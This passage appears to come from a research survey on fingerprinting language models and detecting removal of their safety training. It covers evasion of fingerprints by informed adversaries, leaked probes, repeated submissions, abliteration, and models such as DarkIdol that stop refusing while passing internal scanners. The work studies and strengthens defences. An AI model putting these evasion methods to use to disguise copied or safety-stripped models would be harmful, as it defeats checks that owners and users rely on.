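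Merging is easier for most methods to handle because the merged model is close to all the models it combines. But TrFP's lowest scores in the table were for merged models, perhaps because averaging several models produces a path through the layers that matches none of them exactly. Quantization had little effect in most cases, but the ICS of one quantized model, OLMo-2-7b, was just 0.007.

TensorGuard's tests used fine-tuned models and reported only the group assigned to each, so there are no comparable scores for merging or heavy pruning.

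Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. For WizardMath, a fine-tune of Llama-2-7b on 1.8 billion tokens, Zhang and colleagues report a PCS of 0.025, whereas Tang and colleagues report 0.9996. Misalignment may explain the gap. If fine-tuning adds even one token to the vocabulary and the examiner joins all the weights into a single vector, every later weight is compared with the wrong counterpart. Results for ICS after reordering also differ. Zhang and colleagues found 0.19 for Llama-2-7b, while Tang and colleagues found 1.00 for two other models, as the design of the score implies.

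A developer can merge models by training one to imitate the outputs of several others, instead of averaging their weights. Zhang and colleagues report that REEF recognized all three sources of a model made this way, but the three scores (0.9278, 0.9701 and 0.9991) are identical to those they give for three pruned versions of Llama. This is probably a copying error, so the scores are not reliable evidence that REEF works on models merged this way.

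### Testing for independent training

A score of 0.7 is hard to interpret without knowing what independent models would score. The test by Zhu and colleagues supplies that baseline for each pair by comparing a model with shuffled copies of itself. Earlier researchers had found plain distance between weights unreliable, because some related models were further apart than unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues got reliable results from the same distance by ranking it among the distances for the shuffled copies. A shuffled copy contains the same weights as the original, so the comparison depends only on their order.

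With 99 copies, the p-value can't go below 0.01. To get stronger evidence, Zhu and colleagues match each hidden unit in one model with its most similar partner in the other, without using any unit twice. Independent models should give a random order, while a fine-tune should mostly match each unit with the one in the same position. With four units, a random matching would put them all in order once in 24 times. These models have thousands of units per layer, so the probability is tiny. The test combines the results from all the layers.

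Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same architecture, which form 69 related and 141 independent pairs. They detected every related pair, including Llama 2 and Llemma. The p-values they list as examples are too small to store as standard 64-bit numbers. They also tested the leaked Mistral model from 2024 and found that it was not independent of Llama 2 70B.

Their hardest test of credibility compared two models that had the same architecture and training data and differed only in random initialization and data order. At four points during training, none of the exact tests gave a p-value below 0.05. The test that also works on shuffled models gave one, 0.027, but one such result among 16 is about what chance would produce. A fingerprint that mostly measured architecture or training data would have wrongly marked the two models as related. However, the models had trained on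 at most 18 billion tokens, which is little by current standards.

The exact test requires both models to have the same architecture, but the test that withstands shuffling does not. The second test can also show which parts of two models are related. Zhu and colleagues used it to work out which layers Meta had taken from Llama 3.1 8B to build the smaller Llama 3.2 models.

### The Pangu dispute

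The difference between a high score and a calibrated test became important in July 2025. Huawei had released Pangu Pro MoE at the end of June. It is an open-weight *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. On July 4, a group called HonestAGI posted a paper accusing Huawei of building it from Qwen2.5-14B, an Alibaba model that does not use this design.

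In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) computed the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's four attention matrices, which gave four curves from the first layer to the last. They rescaled each curve to remove its overall level and spread, then measured the correlation between two models' corresponding curves. For Huawei's Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the four correlations ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927. Most other pairs among twelve models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. They concluded that Huawei had made Pangu by converting the Qwen model into a mixture of experts and continuing to train it.

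Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this the next day, saying it had developed and trained the model independently on Huawei's own Ascend chips (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). zhangxinyue (2025) reports in TMTPost that the accusers had also pointed to an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's published code. The lab acknowledged using other developers' open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The notice is therefore evidence that Huawei reused code, but not that it reused weights. The accusers' analysis was later deleted from GitHub, according to The Decoder.

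The correlation is suggestive, but the method has several weaknesses. Each curve has only one point per layer, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar values. Two curves that both rise with depth will correlate strongly whatever their origin. For example, the sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, 11, 13, 14 have a correlation of 0.99. Yoon and colleagues call an accidental match extremely unlikely, but they don't calculate how often independent models would match this well, and twelve models are too few to estimate it. They also report correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, which includes separately trained models of different sizes, so 0.927 is less exceptional than it looks.

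In tests on models with known parents, the curves of several fine-tuned models stayed close to their parents', as did those of a Qwen model that Alibaba had converted into a mixture of experts. These results support the method's resilience to modification, but the dispute is about whether the method is credible.

GhostSpec provides some further support for the accusation. Wang and colleagues found a similarity of 0.93 between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, higher than the 0.87 between Qwen2.5-14B and Alibaba's coding model from the same line. But both methods use attention weights, so their results are not fully independent. GhostSpec also gave a similarity of 0.78 for Llama-2-13b and Qwen1.5-14b, which come from different companies and have no known connection. Wang and colleagues conclude that Pangu may be related to the Qwen model but that confirming this needs further evidence. Checkpoints from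 the start of Pangu's training would be more direct evidence, because only a model trained from scratch begins with random weights.

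## Tests in which the adversary knows the fingerprint

Few of the developers whose altered models appear in those experiments had anything to hide. Somebody passing off a copy does, and their chances of lowering the similarity score depend on what they know. An informed adversary may know up to five things:

1. that an owner or a platform uses some fingerprint,
2. which method it is,
3. the reference model with which the examiner will compare the altered one,
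4. the probe set, or part of it, and
5. the verdict on each altered version they submit.

An adversary can usually get both the method and the reference model easily, because researchers publish their methods and a copier must already have the original model. If the fingerprint uses weights alone, as PCS and GhostSpec do, the adversary has everything needed to calculate the score of every altered version privately, as anyone could with a k-gram birthmark. The examiner can keep something secret only if the fingerprint is measured on inputs, since those inputs can be withheld.

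### How much the adversary knew

Most designers define robustness without assuming that the adversary knows anything about the fingerprint. Xu and colleagues, for example, mention only changes to the model, its inputs and the method for selecting its words. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026), a paper on planted fingerprints, assumes an adversary who may know that a fingerprint exists but not what form it takes.

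*SELF* (2025) describes another intrinsic fingerprint, computed from the singular values and eigenvalues of matrices built from the weights. *FNF* (2026) describes one that compares groups of units that become active together. LLMPrint, in the last row, fingerprints a model by querying it.

| Fingerprint | Changes tested | What the adversary knew |
|---|---|---|
| TensorGuard | Fine-tuning | Nothing |
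| SELF | Fine-tuning, pruning, quantization | Nothing |
| REEF | Ordinary edits and reordering | That examiners may compare weights directly |
| FNF | Pruning, changes of architecture, reordering and rescaling | That examiners may compare weights directly |
| GhostSpec | Fine-tuning aimed at the fingerprint | Method and reference model |
| TrFP | Fine-tuning aimed at the fingerprint | Method and reference model, but not the probes |
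| AttnDiff | Fine-tuning aimed at the fingerprint | Method, reference model and 20% to 80% of a probe pool |
| LLMPrint | Changes aimed at the fingerprint | Three levels, up to everything about the fingerprint |

None of the first four rows includes an adversary who has studied the fingerprint. Reordering is a deliberate disguise, but it only works against someone who compares weights position by position. When Tang and colleagues reordered everything they could in two models, PCS fell to 0.09 and 0.04 while TrFP stayed at about 0.997. They had already proved that reordering can't change TrFP's score, so this experiment tests the proof and the code, not how TrFP would do against someone who had read the paper and chosen a different change.

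Wang and colleagues tested GhostSpec against an adversary with full knowledge. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights to keep its abilities while moving its singular values away from the original's. They conclude that the singular values are difficult to change significantly without hurting performance. If that holds up, it is more reassuring than any result that relies on secret probes, because it does not depend on keeping anything secret. But they tested only one small model and give no figures for similarity or performance.

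### TrFP with private probes

Tang and colleagues describe a fuller test of TrFP, which measures how activations change from layer to layer. In this test, the adversary knows everything about TrFP except the owner's probes. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should remain secure when everything about it except the key is public. For TrFP, the key is the probe set.

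The adversary starts with a copy of Falcon3-7b or Qwen3-1.7b and fine-tunes it for 1,000 steps to lower its TrFP score while keeping it good at its task. They use LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights in place and trains a small number of additional ones. The adversary can't compute the score on the owner's 200 probes, so they use 200 of their own. Tang and colleagues tested pressures of 0, 1, 5 and 10, where pressure is the importance of lowering the score relative to keeping the model good at its task. A pressure of 0 is ordinary fine-tuning. Every 100 steps, they measured the model's performance and its score on each set of probes.

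The score quickly fell towards −1, the lowest possible value, on the adversary's own probes, but for both models it stayed above the threshold of 0.5 throughout on the owner's private probes. Increasing the pressure lowered the private score by a limited amount and soon made little further difference, while the damage to the model kept growing. For Falcon3-7b, raising the pressure from 5 to 10 barely lowered the private score further but substantially worsened performance.

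So the protection came from keeping the probes secret. With the probes, this adversary could push the score as low as they liked. A score near −1 would look suspicious, because unrelated models average 0.248, but the adversary could stop at an inconspicuous value.

Staying above 0.5 is also a fairly modest result. Related models averaged 0.887 in the main comparison, so a private score could fall a long way and still count as a match. The test started from an otherwise unaltered model. Ordinary merging alone lowered one model's score to 0.80, and Tang and colleagues didn't test such a change together with deliberate evasion.

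The adversary's probes came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests truthfulness, and the owner's came from ToxiGen, a dataset used to study toxic language. This difference made evasion harder than necessary. The paper names ToxiGen as TrFP's default source, so a well-informed adversary could have practised on similar text. A fairer test would draw both sets of probes from one source and keep only the owner's selection secret.

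The sample is also small, with six attempts at evasion, covering two models at three levels of pressure. Even if the attempts were independent, six failures would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of nearly 40%. All six attempts used LoRA. Tang and colleagues ran them against TrFP, which they had designed and had little incentive to break, and they leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work. Their adversary also wanted a low score, whereas somebody hiding safety removal would want a high one.

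### When some of the secret leaks

Part of a probe set may leak. *AttnDiff* tests this on two related Gemma 2 models. Its probes come in pairs, and the adversary had seen between 12 and 48 pairs from a pool of 60. The table shows the altered model's similarity to the original on the pairs the adversary had seen, on the rest of the pool, and on 60 fresh pairs.

| Pairs seen | Score on seen pairs | Score on the rest of the pool | Score on fresh pairs |
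|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.738 | 0.967 | 0.991 |
| 24 | 0.964 | 0.935 | 0.990 |
| 36 | 0.934 | 0.964 | 0.988 |
| 48 | 0.917 | 0.987 | 0.988 |

The adversary hardly affected the score on fresh pairs, which was about 0.998 after ordinary fine-tuning. *AttnDiff* takes this as support for keeping a private reserve of probes and replacing any that leak. The unseen pairs from the leaked pool scored slightly lower than the fresh ones at every level, which suggests that a change fitted to some probes partly carries over to similar ones. That is a reason to take the shared-source problem in the TrFP test seriously.

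But this adversary was too weak for the test to show much about secrecy. Even on the pairs they had seen, the score fell below 0.9 only once. They had only 96 training steps, and they trained the model to shrink the shifts in attention that AttnDiff measures, not to lower the similarity score itself. Oddly, the score dropped most when they knew the fewest pairs, perhaps because the same number of steps had to cover fewer pairs.

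Whether a score of 0.738 counts as evasion depends on what unrelated models score. *AttnDiff* reports less than 0.22 for them in its headline comparison, which would make 0.738 a clear match. Tang and colleagues used the same method and measured an average of 0.751 for unrelated models. By that standard, the altered model already looks unrelated on the leaked pairs.

### One fingerprint at three levels

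*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests the same fingerprint against adversaries with different levels of knowledge. The method, LLMPrint, uses 300 prompts, each of which makes the original model slightly more likely to begin its answer with one word than another, such as *cat* rather than *dog*. The examiner counts how many of these 300 word choices a suspect model shares and compares that count with the counts for 13 unrelated models. LLMPrint worked well against ordinary fine-tuning, recognizing about 95% of 90 models derived from Llama 3 8B with no false matches.

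Hu and colleagues then took derived models that LLMPrint had correctly recognized and had adversaries with different knowledge alter them.

| What the adversary knew | Models still recognized |
|---|---|
| The general idea | 96.7% |
| The method and its settings, but not the word pairs | 16.7% |
| Everything, including the prompts and word pairs | 0% |

Hu and colleagues read these results as evidence of strong robustness, but the middle row is hard to reconcile with that, because five of the six copies escaped detection even though the word pairs remained secret. They point out that this adversary also knew the instruction that begins every prompt, which they consider more than a real one would know. An owner could choose a different instruction, but the one they used is printed in the paper and would count as public under Kerckhoffs's principle.

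Secrecy protected TrFP but not LLMPrint, plausibly because LLMPrint's secret is easier to guess. TrFP's probes can be ordinary text on any subject, whereas LLMPrint's prompts all set the same kind of task. LLMPrint's word pairs come from a published list of 20 categories with 20 words each, and both words in a pair belong to the same category, so there are at most 20 × 190 = 3,800 pairs.

LLMPrint's prompts are also designed to be close to the point where the original model would change its preference, so the trade-off that Yang and colleagues described for classifiers applies here too. The three recognition rates are reported without a measure of how well the altered models still worked, so we can't tell how much the evasion impaired them.

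Other query-based fingerprints have done no better. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten fingerprints that are checked through queries alone. They evaded verification for all ten, and did so completely for eight, although two of those eight held up slightly better when the owner matched answers more loosely. Most of the ten were planted rather than intrinsic, and they didn't test white-box fingerprints, which use a model's weights or activations.

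### Keeping probes secret

Private probes help because an adversary can fit their changes to the model only to text they have. Lowering the score on unseen text requires a more general change to the model, and in the TrFP experiment the attempt to find one damaged the model.

How long the secret lasts depends partly on who runs the suspect model. An examiner who has the weights can run the model privately, so the measurement reveals nothing to the adversary. If the fingerprint relies on queries, the examiner has to send the probes to a server that the adversary may control. The adversary can then record them, or recognize them as probes and refuse to answer. When Hu and colleagues applied a standard filter for unnatural text, it blocked about a fifth of LLMPrint's prompts, but enough got through that the recognition rate fell by only about one or two percentage points. Even so, an owner who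 checks repeatedly will gradually disclose the whole set of prompts.

Disputes can also expose probes. An accused developer will reasonably want to see the evidence, including the probe inputs that produced it. Anyone who has seen those inputs can alter the next copy to evade them, so the owner needs new probes for the next case.

With white-box methods, an examiner can renew the test quickly by running both models on new inputs, with no retraining. *AttnDiff* reports that 60 pairs take about five minutes on one graphics card for a model with 7 billion weights. TrFP needs more inputs, since its scores fluctuated with 10 or 20 probes and settled at 100 to 200. But Tang and colleagues found that it separated a related model from six unrelated ones with probes from any of five collections, so an owner has plenty of text to choose from. LLMPrint takes much longer to renew because its prompts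 require a lengthy search. A new set of 300 takes about 60 hours on a single graphics card.

Secret probes can also harm the accused, because an owner could search for inputs on which an independent model happens to look like a copy. *SELF* presents its reliance on weights alone as protection against such false claims. An owner who uses probes could publish a cryptographic hash of the set before examining any suspect and reveal the probes later. Anyone could then verify that the owner hadn't picked them to fit the accused model, though the owner couldn't reuse them once they were public.

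### What repeated verdicts reveal

Even perfectly secret probes don't stop an adversary from trying again. Suppose a platform checks every upload, and each altered version independently has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that *n* versions all fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

Over 20 submissions, the adversary's chance of succeeding at least once is 64%. Fourteen submissions are enough to make success more likely than failure. To keep the overall chance at 5% across 20 submissions, the platform would have to lower the chance for each one to about 0.26%.

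Real submissions aren't independent, because versions of one model have much in common and may all fail for the same reason. Repeated attempts are therefore less useful to the adversary than the formula suggests. But an adversary who learns from each verdict can use it to choose the next version. A numerical score helps them more than a pass or fail, because it shows whether a change moved the model in the right direction even when the version fails. It therefore makes sense to keep the score private, but a platform that removes every model that fails can't hide the verdict entirely.

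Drawing new probes for each check keeps the adversary from gradually learning which changes get past a fixed set, but it also gives a borderline model another chance every time somebody uploads it. One remedy is to keep a record of rejected models and treat close relatives as repeat submissions. An ordinary lineage fingerprint could help find those relatives.

None of the tests in the first table let the adversary resubmit and see the verdict. The scores of the rewritten Python projects varied widely from run to run, which gives some idea of how much chance alone can change a score. Limiting submissions would do very little to protect a fingerprint without secrets, because the adversary can compute the score privately as often as they like.

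### What a convincing test would include

A defence against *adversarial examples*, inputs altered slightly to make a model go wrong, can look strong simply because nobody has designed an attack against it. Researchers in that field therefore use *adaptive attacks*, each built for the particular defence being tested. Nasery and colleagues take the same approach to fingerprints, citing a 2020 paper on such defences by Tramer, Carlini, Brendel and Madry, and assume that the adversary knows the procedure for making fingerprints but not the random choices behind a particular one.

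In a test of a white-box fingerprint, the adversary should directly attack the score that the examiner will use. The tester should also confirm that the adversary succeeds when given the probes. If the adversary fails with the probes, failing without them is no evidence that keeping them secret helped. The TrFP experiment passes this check easily, but the one in *AttnDiff* mostly doesn't.

A tester should also keep raising the adversary's effort, and try different kinds of change, until further effort stops helping the adversary. In the TrFP experiment, the private score did level off as the pressure increased, but only for one form of fine-tuning with a fixed number of steps. *AttnDiff* stopped at 96 steps, so its results can't show what ten times the effort would have done.

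Evasion is only useful to a copier if the model still works, so a test has to report the model's quality alongside its fingerprint score. Nasery and colleagues measured quality on four benchmarks, covering instruction following, mathematics, difficult knowledge questions and factual recall. *AttnDiff* used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and its results show that the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. The altered models had perplexities between 22.0 and 23.7, compared with 27.7 for the starting model, so evasion seems to have done no harm relative to that baseline. Ordinary fine-tuning brought perplexity down to between 19.7 and 19.9, so the evading copier ended up with a worse model than it could otherwise have had.

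A good test would also fix the threshold in advance and apply it to unrelated models with the same architecture, using the same probes. Otherwise a fingerprint could appear to resist evasion only because the examiner accepted lower scores as matches. People with no stake in the method should run at least some of the tests. Nasery and colleagues did something close to this for query-based fingerprints, but TrFP, GhostSpec and AttnDiff have so far been tested only against adversaries chosen by their designers.

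In a test of an integrity check, an adversary who knows the fingerprint would remove a model's safety training and then try to keep the fingerprint measurement unchanged.

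## Laboratory measurements of safety removal

Most published measurements of safety removal don't involve an adversary who knows about the measurement. Researchers took checkpoints that had lost their refusals, from people who weren't trying to hide it, and checked whether some internal measurement had changed. A fingerprint that fails this much easier test is unlikely to do better against someone trying to evade it.

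### The refusal direction

Much of this work starts from the *refusal direction*, a measurement introduced in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). To obtain it, the examiner

1. runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones,
2. records the activations at one layer, at a fixed position near the end of each prompt,
3. averages the activations over each set, and
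4. subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one and rescales the result to length 1.

If μ₊ is the average for harmful requests and μ₋ the average for harmless ones, the direction is

r = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

Suppose a model has only two activations, which average (5, 6) on harmful requests and (2, 2) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8). Averaging over many requests removes most of what is specific to any single request. When the researchers added the direction to a model's activations, the model refused harmless requests, so the direction can cause refusals as well as accompany them.

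The refusal direction can serve as a fingerprint because it depends on the arbitrary order of a model's activations. A fine-tuned model inherits that order from its parent, so their directions should be nearly the same. Two independently trained models may both refuse harmful requests, but their directions should align only by chance. The cosine similarity of two random directions is typically about 1/√d in magnitude, where d is the number of activations. For d = 4,096, a common size, that is about 0.016.

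### Xu and Sheng's fingerprint

Xu and Sheng compute the direction at every layer from about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts, then average it over the middle 90% of the layers. Using only 500 prompts gave nearly the same fingerprint.

The fingerprinting method matched all 76 altered models in the main test to the correct one of six families. Size alone would distinguish most of these families, since the original models had between 2 billion and 70 billion weights, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. The average margin reported for merged models is also hard to explain. The correct family beat the runner-up by 0.796 on average, but none of the seven merges listed separately scored above 0.785 against its own parent.

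The test on unrelated models is more convincing. Xu and Sheng compared eight independently trained models of similar size, and every pair's similarity was within 0.031 of 0, about what random directions would give. But this result has little to do with refusal, because almost any direction, such as one separating recipes from travel questions, should also be unrelated in two independent models. The same dependence on order makes the fingerprint vulnerable to reordering, as PCS is.

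### Whether a lower score indicates tampering

Xu and Sheng chose the refusal direction because it stays stable under many common changes. They treat a drop to about 0.5 as a sign of tampering, although a pruned model scored lower. They say standard derivatives score above 0.80, but their own results don't support this.

| Change | Models | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 7 | 0.97–0.99 |
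| Adapters (a small set of added weights) | 7 | 0.80–0.96 |
| Fine-tuning | 7 | 0.68–0.93 |
| Merging | 7 | 0.67–0.79 |
| Distillation | 1 | 0.57 |
| Broken safety training | 2 | 0.47 and 0.50 |
| Pruning | 1 | 0.30 |

(The figures for distillation and pruning are similarities to a quantized copy of the original, which is nearly the same thing.)

All seven merges scored below 0.80, as did two of the seven fine-tuned models. A cut-off of 0.55 would separate the two broken models from every merge and fine-tune, but no cut-off can flag the broken models without also flagging the pruned one. The gap between 0.50 and 0.57 is also too narrow to rely on, given only two broken models on one side and one distilled model on the other.

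The distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, is weaker evidence against the claim than the merges and the pruned model. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) points out that there is no record of any safety-specific training for this model, so its low score may partly reflect weaker refusals.

Even the drop to 0.5 may have another cause. Both broken models derive from Llama 3, but the only Llama originals on Xu and Sheng's list are Llama 3.1. If Xu and Sheng compared the broken models with Llama 3.1, the difference between the two releases may explain some of the drop. Scoring an intact Llama 3 model would have settled this. It would also have been useful to score the broken models on a direction unrelated to safety, such as the recipe-and-travel direction. If that score had also fallen to 0.5, the drop would mean only that the models had changed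 a lot.

Xu and Sheng acknowledge that they haven't tested an adversary who targets the fingerprint.

### Measuring separation with AMS

The contrast along a direction can fade even when the direction itself doesn't change. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) measures that contrast with AMS (Activation-based Model Scanner), a free tool from Google. AMS uses 16 pairs of similar prompts for each of three concepts. One pair has a question about building an explosive device at home and another about building a birdhouse at home.

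AMS computes the direction from these pairs and then takes the dot product of each prompt's activations with it, which gives one number per prompt. The *separation* is

separation = (m₊ − m₋) / s

where m₊ and m₋ are the average numbers for the harmful and harmless prompts and s is the typical spread within each group. If the averages are 9 and 1 and the spread is 2, the separation is 4, which Messenger writes as 4σ. AMS tries the layers between 40% and 80% of the way through the model and uses the one with the largest separation.

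It then offers two checks:

- **A standalone check.** A model passes if its separation is above 3.5σ for every concept. Between 2σ and 3.5σ it gets a warning, and below 2σ AMS rates it critical.
- **A reference check.** The examiner compares the model with a trusted original. The two directions must have a cosine similarity above 0.8, and the separation must differ by less than 20%.

Reordering a model's internal numbers would disrupt the reference check, which compares two directions position by position, but would not disrupt the standalone check. In a test on one Llama model, quantizing each weight to 4 bits lowered the separation only slightly, from 5.67σ to 5.42σ.

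Messenger ran AMS on 14 models: seven instruction-tuned models as their developers released them, two base models with no safety training, two abliterated models and three other "uncensored" ones. *Abliteration* is safety removal by editing the weights so that the refusal direction has no effect.

To test how well the thresholds would work on new models, Messenger recalculated them from 13 models, classified the remaining one, and repeated this for each of the 14. This classified 10 models correctly, or 71%. Calling every model intact would have been correct for 7. With so few models, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 42% to 92%.

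Two of the four errors are arguable. In one, AMS rated an abliterated Llama model critical when its label was only a warning. In the other, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 had a separation of only 1.39σ, although it came straight from its developer. Messenger counts this result in AMS's favour because the model complied with 95% of harmful requests. That is fair if the aim is to find models that don't refuse, but the result is a false alarm if the aim is to tell whether a model has been tampered with, since nobody had removed anything. The other two errors were uncensored models that passed.

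### How reliable the separation is

AMS inflates the separation by measuring it on the same 32 prompts it uses to fit the direction. If a model's activations were 4,096 independent random numbers for each prompt, with no real difference between harmful and harmless prompts, the two averages would still differ by chance. The separation along that accidental difference would be about √(2 × 4,096 / 16), or 23σ. Real activations are far from random, and the two Llama base models scored below 1σ, so the inflation can evidently be small. But a 4σ separation on this measure is not overwhelming statistical evidence, as a 4σ result would usually be.

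The choice of prompts also matters a lot. Messenger redrew the 16 pairs at random 1,000 times, allowing repeats, to get a 95% interval for each model and concept. Half the intervals were wider than 3.4σ, and 62% included the 3.5σ threshold. Messenger recommends using the lower end of the interval instead of the single measurement. On harmful content, four of the six intact models that scored above 3.5σ would then fall below it.

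The intervals look unreliable. For one model, the original measurement lies above its interval, which Messenger attributes to the upward bias, but for both Llama base models it lies below. Redrawing with repeats puts several copies of the same prompt into a group, which probably distorts the intervals too.

Messenger also gave each model 20 harmful requests and compared its compliance rate with its separation. The correlation was −0.55, so separation accounts for about 30% of the variation in compliance. The compliance measure is rough because it relies on finding stock refusal phrases near the start of an answer. By this measure, the intact Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 57% of the requests.

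### Four classes of modification

The most useful result is Messenger's classification of the ways a model can lack refusals. The table gives the similarity between the model's direction and that of an intact relative.

| Class | Example | Separation | Direction similarity | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | Dolphin 2.9 | 1.32σ | 0.38 | 95% |
| Abliteration with collapse | A Llama 3.1 model | 3.33σ | 0.55 | 93% |
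| Abliteration without collapse | A Gemma 2 model | 4.54σ | 0.83 | 100% |
| Behavioural fine-tuning | DarkIdol, from Llama 3.1 | 5.45σ | "Preserved" | 97% |

AMS works well on models trained on data without refusals, such as Dolphin. It also raises a warning for the abliterated Llama model, whose unmodified parent scored 5.67σ.

The abliterated Gemma model passes the standalone check. Messenger reports that the reference check catches it because its direction has rotated, but the published numbers don't support this. The similarity of 0.83 is above the cut-off of 0.8, and the separation changed by about 15%, within the permitted 20%. The similarity fell as low as 0.70 at some layers, so a stricter rule could have caught the model. However, a stricter rule could also flag models that nobody had altered to remove refusals. Xu and Sheng's fingerprint is not quite the same measurement, but their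 main table has 28 such models, which were quantized, adapted, fine-tuned or merged, and 10 of them fall below 0.8.

Messenger attributes the Gemma result to the particular way the model was abliterated. A simpler explanation may be that Gemma separates harmful from harmless prompts before any safety training, so removing that training needn't reduce the separation. A table in the paper's appendix gives a separation of 5.29σ for Gemma's base model, higher than the 4.66σ for the intact instruction-tuned version. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, likewise found that safe and unsafe concepts are separable inside pretrained models. Both base models in Messenger's main analysis came from the Llama family, where the separation was close to zero.

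### An intact signature in a model that complies

DarkIdol is the most serious failure. Its separation of 5.45σ is almost the same as its parent's 5.67σ and well above the threshold, yet it complied with 97% of the harmful requests. (The paper also gives this as 19 of 20, or 95%. Counting one partial answer as half would explain the difference.) Messenger looked for a layer that would expose it, but the separation never fell below 4.01σ between 20% and 90% of the way through the model. Messenger also reports that the direction was intact, but gives no similarity score for it.

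Nobody knows exactly how DarkIdol's maker trained it. Messenger suggests that the training changed how the model turns its internal state into words but left the middle layers, which AMS measures, mostly unchanged. There is no sign that the maker, an ordinary uploader, was trying to evade a scanner, so they apparently produced by accident the result that an informed adversary would want.

DarkIdol and the Gemma model are each the only example of their class, so they can't show how common such cases are. But Hurtado used AMS as a baseline for the two-signal audit and found that, on a larger set of public checkpoints, AMS missed more than half of the uncensored models with either check.

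Google's account of AMS changed as the evidence came in. The first version of the paper, *AMS* (2026), published on April 10, said that DarkIdol had "unexpectedly passed", perhaps because somebody had mislabelled it. The later test of compliance ruled out mislabelling. Google's blog post of April 27, *Introducing AMS* (2026), doesn't mention DarkIdol. It presents AMS as a quick way to check whether a downloaded model is safe to run and says that the geometric structure collapses when someone removes safety training. The published paper is much more cautious. Messenger, who works for Google Cloud, recommends AMS only as a first screen and says that models that pass still need testing on harmful requests.

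### Large deviations from a reference

*Safety-Alignment Removal as a Model-Identity Failure* (Coslett, 2026) treats safety removal as a change of identity, which a fingerprint can check for without looking for refusal. Coslett argues that a file can have valid credentials, and the agent running it can be authorized, while the model inside is no longer the one that the surrounding controls were designed for. The method compares a structural measurement of the model with an enrolled original and accepts the model if the deviation is below a threshold.

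Coslett tested published checkpoints from two model families, which people had altered with several tools. These checkpoints deviated by 7.6 to more than 2,300 times the acceptance threshold, so the measurement is sensitive to this kind of editing.

Such multiples are weak evidence of how well a method distinguishes safety removal from other changes. With a very tight threshold, almost any edit produces a large multiple. If a harmless fine-tune deviated by 50 times the threshold, a checkpoint at 7.6 times would look less suspicious. The size of the deviation doesn't measure lost safety either. All the checkpoints came from tools for removing refusals, yet the largest deviation is about 300 times the smallest. To answer the integrity question, the method would need to give lower values for merges, fine-tunes and pruned models, as Xu and Sheng's would.

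Coslett also has a commercial interest in the result. The copyright belongs to Coslett and a company, Fall Risk AI, and four pending patent applications cover the work. An earlier paper in the same series, *Beneath the Character* (2026), calls the structural identity of a model "provably impossible to forge". The altered checkpoints can't test that claim, because their makers wanted to remove refusals and weren't trying to forge anything or keep Coslett's measurement unchanged. Hurtado notes that Coslett leaves open whether someone who knows the detector could evade it, as do Xu and Sheng.

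### Refusing and recognizing harm

A model can recognize that a request is harmful and still comply with it. A difference in how it processes harmful and harmless prompts may therefore reflect recognition, refusal or both. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to tell the two apart.

Chat software places a user's request inside a template, so a few fixed tokens usually come between the request and the model's answer. Zhao and colleagues compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template. At the first position, the activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, and at the second by whether the model was going to refuse. A harmful request that the model accepted therefore clustered with the harmful requests at the first position and with the accepted ones at the second.

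Zhao and colleagues also asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. The models normally answered no. Shifting the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to yes, while shifting them along the refusal direction generally didn't. The second result is somewhat ambiguous, because refusals often begin with "no" too. Zhao and colleagues accept that the refusal direction may mainly make refusal wording more likely.

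They also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changes its internal judgement of harm. This could explain the DarkIdol result. If AMS mostly measures whether a model recognizes harm, a model that still recognizes it but has stopped refusing would look intact. It would also explain how the Gemma base model got a high score without any safety training.

The result also depends on which layer the examiner measures. *HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) compared the two directions at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They were most similar around layer 12 and nearly at right angles in the later layers. The same pattern appeared in five model families. AMS usually selects a layer just past the middle, and for Llama-3.1-8B it selected layer 16, where the two signals may still be mixed.

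A better integrity check would measure refusal separately from recognition of harm, at the end of the template and in the later layers. An informed adversary would then have to preserve the refusal signal in a model that no longer refuses, which seems harder than preserving its recognition of harm. But the check would still measure only the model's internals, and DarkIdol shows that internal measurements may not match behaviour.

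### Refusals decided during reasoning

All these methods assume that a model has decided whether to refuse by the time it has read the prompt. That is reasonable for a model that answers at once, but reasoning models first write a chain of thought and can decide there.

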